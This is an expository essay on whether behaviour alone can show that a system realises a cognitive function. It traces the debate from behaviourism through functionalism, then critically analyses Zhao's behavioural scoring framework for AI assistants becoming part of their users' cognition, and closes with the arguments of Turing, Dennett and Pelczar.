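# Behavioural measures of cognitive function, and whether behaviour alone can settle that a function is realised

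## What it means to realise a cognitive function

A cognitive function is a capacity, such as remembering, planning or inferring, described by what it does rather than what it is made of. A physical system realises a cognitive function when it carries out that function. Human brains realise many cognitive functions. Philosophers of mind disagree about what other systems could do so, and about how to tell whether a system does. Some accept behavioural sufficiency, the claim that a system has a function if its actual and possible behaviour matches that of a system with the function. Critics reply that a system that lacks the function can produce the same behaviour, or that even a complete functional match with a human mind might leave something out.

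A fair amount of this disagreement turns on what people mean by "function" and "realise", and the meanings have a history.

### From behaviourism to functionalism

Behaviourism flourished in the early and middle twentieth century. Logical behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle held that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), "Henry has a toothache" means something like "Henry tends, all things being equal, to moan and rub his jaw". Scientific behaviourists, led by the psychologists John B. Watson and B. F. Skinner, tried to explain what organisms do from stimuli and behavioural dispositions alone. Part of behaviourism's appeal was that anyone can observe behaviour such as Henry rubbing his jaw, whereas only Henry can introspect his ache.

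Every attempt to spell out the behavioural disposition that "all things being equal" goes with a mental state brings in another mental state, which behaviourists had promised to avoid. A man who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007; first printed in 1980) points out that someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if they know what it is and do not take it for a tube of axle grease. The same problem arose in behaviourist laboratories, where experimenters kept rats below normal body weight and so relied on the rats being hungry, a state that the official theory did not allow for.

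In 1963 Hilary Putnam added a more drastic case, a community of perfect actors who feel pain but who, by a law of their nature, have exactly the dispositions of people who feel none. In the reverse case, a community of perfect pretenders has all the dispositions of people in pain but feels no pain. If both communities are possible, no behavioural disposition is necessary or sufficient for pain.

Functionalists kept behaviourism's link between mental states and behaviour but also included inner states in their account. On their view, a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role: what brings it about, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states. Block identifies two differences from behaviourism. First, functionalists treat mental states as real causes, whereas Ryle treated them like brittleness, which on his account does not cause a glass to break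 and is merely the fact that the glass breaks easily. Second, functionalists define each mental state partly by its relations to other mental states.

A toy machine shows how such a definition works. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, an encyclopedia article that shares its title with the older essay, describes an automaton that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of "1"s. It has two states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1. In S1, a "1" makes it say "Odd" and move to S2. In S2, a "1" makes it say "Even" and move back. What, then, is S1? Block's answer runs as follows. A thing is in S1 if and only if there are two properties, P and Q, such that

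- anything with P that receives a "1" says "Odd" and comes to have Q;
- anything with Q that receives a "1" says "Even" and comes to have P;
- the thing in question has P.

That is all there is to S1. A functionalist hopes to define pain in the same way, with a much longer list of clauses. The definition requires inner states, which a behaviourist would have objected to, but it doesn't specify what they are.

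A functional description does not specify what its states are made of, so the same function can occur in different materials, which philosophers call multiple realisability. P could be a position of gears or a voltage. Block suggests that a drinks machine could even have its parts scattered over the world and linked by radio, and still realise its table of states as long as it took in coins and gave out cans as the table requires. The rival view is that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. Functionalists regarded this as a kind of chauvinism because it seems to imply that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our pains or beliefs, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation.

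Multiple realisability needs a constraint, because otherwise anything could count as realising any function. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. One could label the water's first configuration S1 and its second S2, call the heat it exchanges at each moment "Odd" and then "Even", and claim that the bucket checks parity. Block replies that a genuine realisation must also satisfy the conditionals in the table, which require that the system *would have* gone into a different state, or given a different output, if the input had been different in the relevant way. The bucket fails this condition because it would have done much the same if nobody had shouted. So even on the most relaxed functionalist view, realising a function depends on what a system would do as well as what it does.

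### Three senses of "function"

"Function" itself is ambiguous, and the adding of numbers is enough to bring out three meanings.

In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Addition maps the pair (3, 4) to 7, and a device realises addition in this sense if it gives the right output for every pair in its input range, by whatever means.

A function can also be a causal role, the contribution a part makes to what the whole system does. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, calls such roles systemic functions. Engineers and biologists routinely use them in explanations. For example, one can explain how a factory produces refrigerators by describing what each assembly line does and how the lines fit together. Similarly, one circuit in a calculator might add a column of digits and pass the carry to the next circuit.

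A part's function can also be its purpose, meaning what it was designed or selected to do. An electronic calculator, as Coelho Mollo notes, is supposed to perform certain operations, so it can work properly or fail to. In living things, natural selection takes the designer's place. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* uses the heart as an example. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood because selection favoured hearts that pumped well. Hearts also generate pressure waves, but selection did not favour them for that, so generating waves is not a function. An account based on causal role could count it as one.

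Suppose a calculator's adding circuit has burnt out. Its maker had also stored in memory the answer to every sum a user can enter, and the calculator now looks up each answer there. Does it realise addition?

Taken as a mapping, yes, since every answer comes out right. Taken as a causal role, it depends on how finely one describes the role. Something still supplies sums to the display; nothing adds columns and passes on carries. Taken as purpose, the dead circuit still has the function of adding, much as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping, and it is failing at it. Two people could give opposite answers about this calculator while agreeing on every physical fact about it. (Anyone who thinks purpose is the basic sense can also object that no test of present behaviour reaches a system's history.)

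Replace "addition" with "planning" and the same thing can happen, with the difference that nobody has an agreed description of the columns and carries.

### What is computed, how, and in what material

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three questions about any information-processing device: what it computes and why that is the right thing to compute, what procedure it uses, and what physical material it uses to carry out that procedure. A cash register computes sums, which is appropriate because a bill should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till. It may do this by adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure using different physical materials.

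The levels are only loosely connected. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) illustrate the gap between the upper two in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* with sorting programs. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping adjacent items that are out of order. Merge sort splits the list into pieces, sorts them, and combines the results. Given the same list, both return the same sorted list, so someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which program ran unless they can also time it.

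Campero and colleagues use the scheme to separate two doctrines that are both called functionalism. They discuss consciousness, but the distinction applies to cognition generally. The first doctrine is that having a mind depends only on which mappings a system computes, a view they associate with Alan Turing, who proposed conversational performance as a test for thinking machines. The second is that the procedure used to compute those mappings also matters.

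Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, draws much the same distinction in anatomical terms. A brain has an input surface of sensory neurons, an output surface of motor neurons that drive the body, and internal wiring between the two. Input-output functionalism is the view that systems whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way have the same cognitive properties, whatever their internal wiring. Internal-role functionalism, which Pelczar calls mainstream functionalism and considers the dominant view, defines mental states by their causal relations to one another as well as to inputs and outputs. Two systems could then produce the same outputs from the same inputs but differ mentally because their wiring differs. The extreme test case is Block's lookup-table machine, which finds every reply in a stored list of sensible conversations.

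On Marr's scheme, input-output functionalism belongs to the level of what a system computes, and internal-role functionalism to the level of procedure. The fit is only rough, because Pelczar describes the organisation that mainstream functionalists care about as detailed processing at the level of neurons, which is much finer than what one would naturally call a procedure for planning a journey. An internal-role functionalist therefore has to say how much of the detail counts. If all of it does, multiple realisability almost disappears. Campero and colleagues also describe an older dispute over what makes two physical processes instances of one procedure. Putnam and John Searle thought the answer depended on the observer, while David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini look for it in causal structure and in what the system would do under other conditions. Pelczar classifies Block as now defending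 the level of material, because Block holds that a mind like ours requires a living organism.

Philosophers use the labels "behaviourism" and "functionalism" differently. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block says that behaviourists take the right input-output relations to suffice for a desire, whereas functionalists think the procedure matters too. By that criterion, input-output functionalism counts as behaviourism. Pelczar keeps them apart because behaviourists speak of the dispositions of a body, while input-output functionalists speak of a brain, which would keep its input-output properties even if cut off from its body. Pelczar also counts the philosophers David Lewis and David Armstrong as input-output functionalists, although Lewis's own method of definition, like Block's definition of S1, mentions relations among inner states. Behaviourists and input-output functionalists both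 hold that the wiring is irrelevant, which must be true if behaviour alone is to suffice.

### Defining a function and finding evidence for it

To measure something, a scientist needs an operational definition, which specifies a procedure and the result to look for. A psychologist might define hunger in rats, for the length of an experiment, as a certain loss of body weight. In the 1920s, the physicist Percy Bridgman put the idea in its strong form, calling a concept "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, hunger is nothing more than the weighing. Even Skinner disagreed; a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* states that Bridgman's formula "cannot be taken literally". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on operationalism, philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard the general doctrine as extreme and outmoded.

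Operational definitions remained in use after operationism, the doctrine that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, was abandoned. Lancaster University's psychology glossary calls their practical value undisputed, but gives a cautionary example from the historian of psychology Edwin Boring, who defined intelligence as what an intelligence test measures. Using a test as a measure is unobjectionable, as long as we accept that the test can be wrong about its target. For example, thinness may be a poor measure of hunger in a sick rat, which can be very thin and have no appetite.

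The dispute about behaviour involves two claims. The constitutive claim is that having a cognitive function consists in behaving in the right way, or being disposed to. The evidential claim is that such behaviour is good evidence that a system has the function, whatever having it consists in. Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness*, call these ontological and epistemic behaviourism. They point out that one can believe in inner mental processes and still be willing to infer them from behaviour alone, a position known as methodological behaviourism.

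The constitutive claim says what a function *is*, so a single possible counterexample, however fantastical, refutes it. Putnam's perfect actors are meant to be one. They barely weaken the evidential claim, because even if perfect actors are possible, a doctor who hears a patient groan still has good reason to look for the cause of pain. A real class of systems in which behaviour and function often do not match would damage the evidential claim, as would the loss of a background assumption on which the inference depended. Vorobeva and colleagues argue that we lose such an assumption with artificial intelligence. People can read one another's minds from behaviour because they already assume that human minds work in broadly the same way, whereas a computer program might produce the same behaviour by almost any method.

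Someone who accepts the constitutive claim still needs evidence that a function is realised. Behavioural sufficiency concerns possible as well as actual behaviour, but a tester observes only actual behaviour. Pelczar gives the example of an atheist who plays a believer on stage. The actor behaves like a believer during the performance but lacks a believer's dispositions, which would become clear if someone asked about God in the dressing room. A finite run of tests supports a conclusion about dispositions, and if the constitutive claim is true, that conclusion supports a further one about the function.

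Inner evidence can be gathered without returning to introspection. Vorobeva and colleagues call the causal structure that mediates between stimulus and response a functional property, and they stress that such properties are as publicly observable as any outward movement. Researchers can look for them with a brain scanner or in the structure of a program. The two functionalisms disagree about which publicly observable facts matter.

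The two claims are easy to confuse, especially when a theorist defines a function by its causal role and then measures it by behaviour, as Zhao (2026) does in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*.

### Cognition and experience

Pain is the standard example in this literature, but it is a poor one in one respect, because it has both a functional role and a feel. Phenomenal experience is what it is like for a subject to be in a mental state, for example how a scraped knee hurts or how chocolate tastes. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia. Cognitive properties include believing that a tiger is nearby, wanting not to be eaten and knowing how to get away. Pelczar separates the two by imagining a twin who is physically identical to a person but has no experience. The mental properties the twin shares with the person are cognitive, and those the twin lacks are phenomenal.

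Philosophers disagree about whether such a twin is possible, but one can use the distinction without settling the dispute. A person can be a functionalist about cognition but not about experience. Pelczar, for example, holds that cognitive properties simply are input-output properties, while experience is something further that the laws of nature tie to them.

The distinction also limits what carries over from the debate about conscious machines. Vorobeva and colleagues argue about consciousness, but they say the same form of argument applies to any property that depends on a mediating inner process and does not reduce to behaviour. An input-output functionalist can accept this and still deny that planning or remembering is such a property.

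## A behavioural measure of function realisation, step by step

Gradual Cognitive Externalization, the framework Zhao proposed in April 2026, includes a scoring system, which is rare in arguments about functionalism. The scoring system consists of a number for how far a system realises a given function, a rule for combining those numbers, and a pass mark.

Zhao asks when an AI assistant becomes part of its user's cognition. Suppose a scheduling assistant has followed someone's diary for a year and now keeps their mornings free without asking. It contains a model of how that person plans. On Zhao's view, it can also, under certain conditions, do some of that person's planning, much as a part of their brain does. The term "externalization" covers both recording someone's habits in software, which already happens, and the software becoming a component of their mind, which is a stronger claim.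 The software learns from behaviour, so nobody has to scan a brain, unlike in older proposals for mind uploading.

People have begun to make the recordings. In *Colleague Skill*, Jiang describes an open-source project that went viral in China and promised to distil co-workers, and even Steve Jobs and the Buddha, into downloadable "skills" for AI systems. Zhao starts from this trend but ranks most such skills near the bottom of the scale, because they are descriptions that do not change as the person does.

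The stronger claim goes back to *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Clark and Chalmers argued that a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside. For example, players of the computer game Tetris rotate a falling block on the screen partly to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 300 milliseconds, while rotating the block mentally takes about 1,000. In another example, an imagined man with Alzheimer's disease, Otto, looks up a museum's address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They count the object as part of the person's thinking because the two interact in both directions, and because taking the object away lowers performance just as removing part of the brain would.

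Zhao keeps both conditions and adds to them. Otto's notebook learns nothing about Otto, and Zhao ranks notebooks at the lowest level of the scale, as storage. Language models can have the opposite problem. *The Extended Mind* is usually read as requiring that the user trust the resource automatically, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people who use a language model well do not trust it automatically, so the model is "consulted, not extended".

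### The score, the ratio and the pass mark

The scheme starts with a finite list of observable functions, such as decision-making, temporal planning, communication style and the expression of preferences. For each function c and system S, the realisation score φ(c, S) measures how far S realises c on a scale from 0 to 1. S can be a human brain, an AI system or the two coupled together. (This φ is unrelated to the φ of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.) Behavioural tests determine the score. Zhao gives examples of these tests, such as how accurately an AI system predicts its user's decisions, but does not specify a standard set.

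To follow overall progress, one combines the scores into a ratio:

E(t) = Σ wᵢ·φ(cᵢ, Aₜ) ÷ Σ wᵢ·φ(cᵢ, H₀)

Here Aₜ is the AI system at time t, H₀ is the human baseline, and wᵢ is the weight of function cᵢ. Zhao would weight each function by how often the user exercises it and how much depends on it, using logs of the user's daily life from before the user starts using the assistant.

The pass mark applies to one function at a time. An AI system is functionally equivalent to the human on a chosen set of functions if, for every function in the set,

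φ(c, A) ≥ (1 − δ)·φ(c, H)

where δ is a tolerance that depends on the domain. With δ at 0.1, the AI system has to reach 90 per cent of the human score.

The following numbers are illustrative and come from no study.

| Function | Weight | AI score | Human score | Score needed (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Communication style | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
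| Expressing preferences | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

The weighted AI scores add up to 0.30 + 0.135 + 0.02 = 0.455. The weighted human scores add up to 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.19 = 0.86. Dividing the AI total by the human total gives an E of about 0.53.

Zhao divides the range of E into bands. Below 0.2, a system is a tool. From 0.2 up to 0.5 it is "Coupled", and Zhao places the change from a model of the user to a component of the user in this band. From 0.5 upwards it is "Substitutive" or "Integrated", and has supposedly achieved functional equivalence in at least one domain. The assistant in the table is above 0.5, but none of its functions meets the pass mark. Even planning, its best, reaches only 75 per cent of the human score. The two standards conflict because the bands use a cut-off of a half on an average, while the item-by-item test requires nine-tenths on each item. Zhao does not say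 which should prevail. It is probably best to treat the bands as a rough guide and judge equivalence by the item-by-item test.

The result also depends on the weights. If planning and the expression of preferences swapped weights, E would fall to about 0.34 and the same assistant would drop into the "Coupled" band. This sensitivity supports Zhao's request that researchers report how E changes under different plausible weights.

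E also contains no term for interaction, so a perfect replica of someone would have an E of 1 even if it ran on a server they had never heard of. That score is reasonable for a measure of resemblance, but the bands are meant to rank how deeply a system has entered its user's cognition. Any evidence of that has to come from elsewhere in the framework.

### What a pass would mean

In Zhao's numerical example, people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day with 75 per cent accuracy, "±8% across individuals", and an AI system must reach 69 per cent to pass. The tolerance δ is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Zhao's pass mark follows only if the 8 per cent is already relative to the mean, so that δ is 0.08 and the pass mark is 0.92 × 75. If it means eight percentage points, δ is 8 ÷ 75, or about 0.107, and the pass mark is 67 per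 cent.

How δ is set matters much more than the two percentage points. The more people differ in how well they predict themselves, the larger δ becomes and the lower the score the AI system needs to pass. With a δ of 0.4, it could pass at 45 per cent. That seems the wrong way round for a framework meant to capture what is particular to one person.

The human score is much more plausible as a measure of how predictable a person is than as an account of what deciding consists in. Someone who often surprises themselves is bad at predicting their own decisions but still makes them, and it would be strange to conclude that their brain realises decision-making to degree 0.75. As a measure of predictability, the score may be useful evidence about whether an AI system has learned how the person decides.

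Park, Zou and colleagues ran something close to this test with survey answers in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then asked a language model to answer survey questions as each person would. In the version revised in November 2026, a model given both the interview and the person's answers to other surveys was right 72.8 per cent of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The model reached about 92 per cent of the human figure, which would pass with δ at 0.1. A model given only demographic facts reached 76 per cent of the human figure.

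The same participants also played five economic games with money at stake. The extra information did not help here. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29, compared with 0.21 for people repeating the games. A rule that predicts the sample's average choice for everyone had an error of 0.28. Subtracting each error from 1 gives people an accuracy of 0.79, which puts the pass mark at about 0.71. The average rule scores 0.72, so it would pass, even though it surely does not realise anybody's decision-making.

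A high score can therefore mean very little unless we know what the system would score without information about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people on 164 new outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 when given no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.20. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which describes the dataset behind these twins, reports people's consistency with their own earlier answers as 81.72 per cent. The questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but the model given no information about the person would be at roughly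 nine-tenths of the human level.

Zhao is aware of the danger and requires an AI system to beat a population-level baseline. But this requirement is a separate criterion and not part of φ, so a reader who sees only the score can be badly misled. The baseline can be beaten. In Park and colleagues' survey data, the best-informed simulations agreed with the person they represented 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time.

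All these simulations are static and do not interact with the people they simulate, so by Zhao's standards they are models of those people, however accurate they become.

### Two-way adaptation and causal coupling

Zhao counts an assistant as part of its user's cognition only if the two adapt to each other. The assistant must learn how this particular user makes decisions. The user must come to think in ways that depend on this particular assistant, so that losing it does more harm than switching between equivalent tools would. The two adaptations must also depend on each other and continue for a sustained period, which Zhao proposes should be at least six months. A spell-checker does not qualify because it does not adapt to its users, although they adapt to it.

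Zhao expresses this as I(Hₜ; Aₜ) > τ, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The threshold τ would come from measurements of human collaborators working on the same task. The formula is weaker than the verbal requirement because mutual information has no direction. A dictaphone in the user's pocket would share a lot of information with the user's speech without changing the user. The removal test is needed to show that the user has adapted.

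Even a drop in performance after the assistant is removed is ambiguous, since the user may have lost a skill. Zhao therefore compares the user and assistant together with what the user could do alone at the start. If the pair does at least as well, the function has moved. If both the pair and the unaided user do worse on unfamiliar problems, the user has lost the function.

Causal coupling is the remaining criterion:

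P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) ≠ P(Hₜ₊₁)

The "do" marks an intervention, in which an experimenter sets the AI system's state instead of just observing it. According to the formula, the intervention changes the probabilities of what the user does next. One could test this by randomly altering an assistant's suggestions and tracking the user's later plans. A search engine would pass this test, so Zhao adds that the effect must be personal. The same intervention must affect this user differently from others because of what the assistant has learned about this user.

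Zhao relies heavily on this criterion to answer what Zhao considers the strongest challenge, that an accurate model of a person is no more a part of that person than a weather model is a part of the atmosphere. Zhao replies that a weather model is outside the weather, whereas the assistant is inside the loop of the user's thinking. But being in a causal loop with a process may not be enough to make something part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that philosophers have disputed where coupling ends and constitution begins since Adams and Aizawa's 2001 response to the extended mind. By Zhao's criteria, a deputy who has worked with the same manager for twenty years would look like part of the manager's mind if each has adapted to the other, the deputy can decide as the manager would, and the deputy's advice changes what the manager does. A committed believer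 in extended minds might accept that, but most people would say that the deputy and the manager have separate minds.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole framework over time. Zhao cites studies in which programmers reorganised their work around a coding assistant and writers' opinions shifted towards those of a language model, but acknowledges that neither measured all the conditions for two-way adaptation at once. The wider evidence also seems thin. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in seven. Only eleven of the 50 followed people beyond a single episode.

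A recent trial shows why such a test would need a good control group. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that had their survey answers, and the rest used one with no personal information. Repeated exposure changed participants' views of the model's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. Without the impersonal model for comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken those changes for a sign of coupling. The trial was also much shorter than six months. For now, the framework is a proposal with testable formulas.

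### The no-residual hypothesis

None of this would show that a function has moved into software if the function needed a component that makes no difference to behaviour, which Zhao calls a behaviourally invisible residual. The framework's central assumption is that no function whose behaviour lies on a "learnable manifold" has such a residual, which amounts to behavioural sufficiency for those functions only.

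Weekly routines illustrate the manifold. A person could arrange a week in an astronomical number of ways, but real weeks follow a few patterns, and a learner that finds those patterns can predict most of the rest. Zhao cites a study of smartphone records that tracked behaviour in seven dimensions and found that the data had a dimension of just under two. Zhao admits that the evidence comes from a few domains, such as phone activity and the brain's control of movement. The evidence may also not extend to differences between people, in which case the framework would cover what people have in common but miss much of what makes them individuals.

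Zhao argues that a residual would have to either have no effect or be detectable, but does not expect the hypothesis to hold everywhere. It is most plausible for planning, deciding, expressing preferences, retrieving knowledge and communicating in a certain style, all of which leave clear traces. It is less plausible for problem-solving strategies, patterns of learning and the allocation of attention, and least plausible for phenomenal experience, the felt side of emotion, self-awareness and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Metacognition is a surprising inclusion, since people show it whenever they bet less on an answer they doubt. If the hypothesis fails for one of these, Zhao treats that as a limit of the framework, and the claims about planning would still stand.

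### Structural correspondence and the score

Zhao gives two descriptions of functional equivalence that do not match. The formula compares φ scores, which come from behavioural tests. The text requires a functionally equivalent system to have three properties. People judging blind must be unable to tell its outputs from a human's. It must handle new inputs about as consistently as the human does. It must also show structural correspondence, meaning that the relations among its internal representations match the relations in the domain they concern. For instance, if a user finds two restaurants similar, the system's internal representations of them should be close together.

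That last property concerns the system's internal workings. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws a related distinction between AI systems designed only to match the outputs of natural cognition and those whose mechanisms must also resemble it, and places most current systems in the first group. Zhao calls for some internal resemblance in the text but leaves it out of the formula.

Zhao requires both structural correspondence and generalisation in order to exclude a table that stores the correct output for every input so far observed. Generalisation alone excludes that table, which fails on any unfamiliar input. But it does not exclude Block's lookup-table machine, whose stored list already covers every conversation a tester could hold with it, so only structural correspondence could exclude that machine.

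Suppose such a machine matches a planner in all actual and possible behaviour but does not plan, because its inner states are not related in the right way. Planning then requires something that makes no difference to behaviour, which is how Zhao defines a behaviourally invisible residual. So if structural correspondence is a requirement beyond behaviour, the no-residual hypothesis is false.

Behavioural tests of the structure don't help distinguish a system that has it from the lookup-table machine. One could repeatedly ask a system which two of three restaurants are most alike and map its tastes from the answers, but the lookup-table machine would give the same answers and so produce the same map.

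Zhao could drop the requirement of structural correspondence, accept that the machine plans, and become an input-output functionalist. Some passages suggest this view, including one where Zhao argues that a system need not compute the processes behind someone's behaviour as long as it learns the behaviour. Or Zhao could keep the requirement, side with internal-role functionalists, and add a test of the system's internal structure to φ. Zhao could also treat structural correspondence as evidence rather than a requirement. Testers can only try a limited number of inputs, and a system with the right internal relations is more likely to do well on the rest. This reading keeps the hypothesis and gives researchers a reason to examine the system's internal structure. It is probably the best version of the view, but Zhao lists the property as required and uses its absence to explain why a thermostat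 does not take over its owner's thinking about temperature.

### A test that cannot find what it looks for

Zhao makes five predictions about AI systems that spend a long time with their users:

- they will predict users' decisions nearly as well as users predict their own;
- judges will be unable to tell their messages from human ones;
- users' thinking will change in ways that reflect the AI system;
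- changes in the system and changes in the user will correlate;
- the systems will detect states such as stress and fatigue nearly as well as a human observer can.

Zhao considers the prediction about stress and fatigue the most speculative. Four of the five falsification conditions are failed predictions that researchers could check. The framework would be false if accuracy stopped improving for more than two years despite at least ten times as much data, if users did not adapt, if AI-generated content always remained distinguishable from human content, or if changes in user and system showed no correlation.

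Under the remaining condition, Zhao would give up the no-residual hypothesis itself for any domain in which a coupled system reproduces all the relevant behaviour with high fidelity but "demonstrably fails to instantiate the cognitive function". Zhao suggests using a transfer test to find such a case. If the system matches its user on the tasks it was trained on but keeps failing at related tasks that the user finds easy, it lacks some underlying competence.

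An assistant might arrange its user's work meetings just as the user would, but plan a family holiday badly. Something is clearly missing, but the bad planning is itself behaviour. The assistant never reproduced all of the user's planning behaviour, and a φ based on a wider set of tasks would have been lower. The transfer test can therefore show that the original tests were too narrow. It cannot reveal a residual that behaviour never shows, because anything it reveals has already affected behaviour. Zhao calls what the test would find a "functionally relevant residual", which is a fair name, but it is not the kind of residual the hypothesis rules out.

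A better behavioural test would have the same limitation. Examining the system's internals might reveal a difference, but it would count against the no-residual hypothesis only for someone who already thought the difference mattered to whether the system plans, which is the point in dispute. The hypothesis is therefore much closer to a constitutive claim about what a function is than to a prediction, and the case for it has to be philosophical. The transfer test is still worth running for the evidential claim, since it would show how often a system that matches a person on one set of tasks fails to match them on the next.

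## The case that behaviour is enough

Zhao's no-residual hypothesis needs a philosophical argument, and philosophers had developed several long before AI assistants existed. Some support the constitutive claim about behaviour, and others support only the evidential one.

### Turing's replacement question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that he thought the question "Can machines think?" was not worth discussing. If the meaning of "think" depends on how people use the word, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he considered absurd. He proposed replacing the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator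 is wrong as often as before.

Typing hides the players' looks and voices but leaves the interrogator free to ask about poetry, chess or anything else. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add two numbers and gives an answer that is 100 too low. The game rewards resemblance to a person, even where a person would do badly. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from us and lose for that reason. This did not trouble him, because his argument required only that playing well should satisfy us that a machine thinks, and it left open what playing badly shows.

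The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replies later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that we have no way of knowing that anyone else feels emotions either. Anyone who demands such knowledge about a machine should, to be consistent, demand it about other people. We accept other people as thinkers without it, so we should accept the test for machines.

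This is an argument about fair standards of evidence, not a claim that thinking consists in conversation, and Turing added that he did not mean to deny that consciousness is mysterious. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, likewise reads the game as a way of judging intelligence, not as a test of what intelligence is. He also recalls Turing's comparison with an oral examination, in which the examiner asks unexpected questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". There are many Turing-like tests, and a friendly chat is much easier to pass than an expert's probing. Rapaport thinks this difference in how hard the examiner tries explains some of the disagreement over whether language models have passed.

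### Belief as a predictable pattern

Turing set aside the question of what thinking is, but Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, makes a claim about what it is to have a belief.

Dennett starts from three strategies we use to predict what things will do. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left on the heat uses the physical stance. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven uses the design stance, which requires knowing what the clock is for but not whether it contains springs or a battery. With people we mostly use the intentional stance. We treat the person as a rational agent, work out what they ought to want and what they ought to believe given what they have been in a position to learn, and predict that they will act accordingly. We apply these assumptions fairly strictly. If a man watched someone load a gun and then says he didn't know it was loaded, we need an extraordinary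 explanation before we believe him.

The intentional stance works almost all the time as a strategy for predicting people, whereas astrology doesn't work. Dennett concludes that to be a believer in the fullest sense is to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance.

Dennett holds that beliefs are objective, but that only someone who adopts the predictive strategy can discern them. His position draws on two views: that having a belief is like having a virus, an inner fact that an observer can only guess at, and that it is like having style, which depends largely on who is judging. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he contrasts an Earthling who uses the strategy with a Martian who charts the physical paths that people take. Without the strategy, the success of the Earthling's prediction would seem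 "marvelous and inexplicable". The pattern that the Earthling uses is real, and talk of belief and desire describes it.

If Dennett is right, any system that fully fits the pattern has beliefs, because there is nothing more to having beliefs than fitting it. The obvious objection is that too many things fit. Dennett himself applies the strategy to clams, and to a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. Perhaps the answer lies in his requirement that the strategy predict behaviour "voluminously", since treating a friend as an agent yields thousands of predictions, compared with one or two for a thermostat. Belief would then come in degrees, which suits a score from 0 to 1.

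### From causal roles to Pelczar's two arguments

In his account, Dennett says little about what inside a person produces the pattern. Armstrong and Lewis, like other functionalists, wanted mental states to be the causes of behaviour. Armstrong, as quoted by Pelczar, described them as states "apt for the bringing about of behaviour of a certain sort". For Armstrong and Lewis, the belief that it is raining is whatever state typically results from seeing rain and typically leads people who want to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. Both thought one could know this just by reflecting on what "belief" means. On their view, a state with the typical causes and effects of a belief is that belief, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is a real one.

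Pelczar accepts that cognition is a matter of inputs and outputs, but he does not think the meanings of words guarantee it. He thinks we posit beliefs and desires to explain what people do, and that we do this so instinctively that we forget we are doing it. His causal argument starts from that explanatory role. He calls behaviour and dispositions "mindlike" if they are of the kind we normally treat as evidence of a mind.

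1. Our cognitive features are whatever is primarily responsible for our mindlike behaviour and dispositions.
2. What is primarily responsible for them is a set of input-output features of our brains.
3. So our cognitive features are input-output features of our brains.

"Primarily responsible" means that the features typically cause the behaviour directly, not through something else they cause. Pelczar calls the first premise a platitude. We ordinarily think that a woman takes her umbrella because she believes it is raining, and that the belief produces the action without a mental intermediary. He considers the second premise uncontroversial, apart from some reflexes.

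A mainstream functionalist, who thinks the brain's internal wiring matters, must deny the first premise. On that view, beliefs lie either in the wiring that supports the input-output features or in the wiring and those features together. The second premise may also be less secure than Pelczar suggests. An input-output feature is largely a fact about how outputs would depend on inputs, and one could say that such a fact summarises what the wiring does and causes nothing itself. A critic who says this can keep the platitude that beliefs cause behaviour and conclude that beliefs are states of the wiring.

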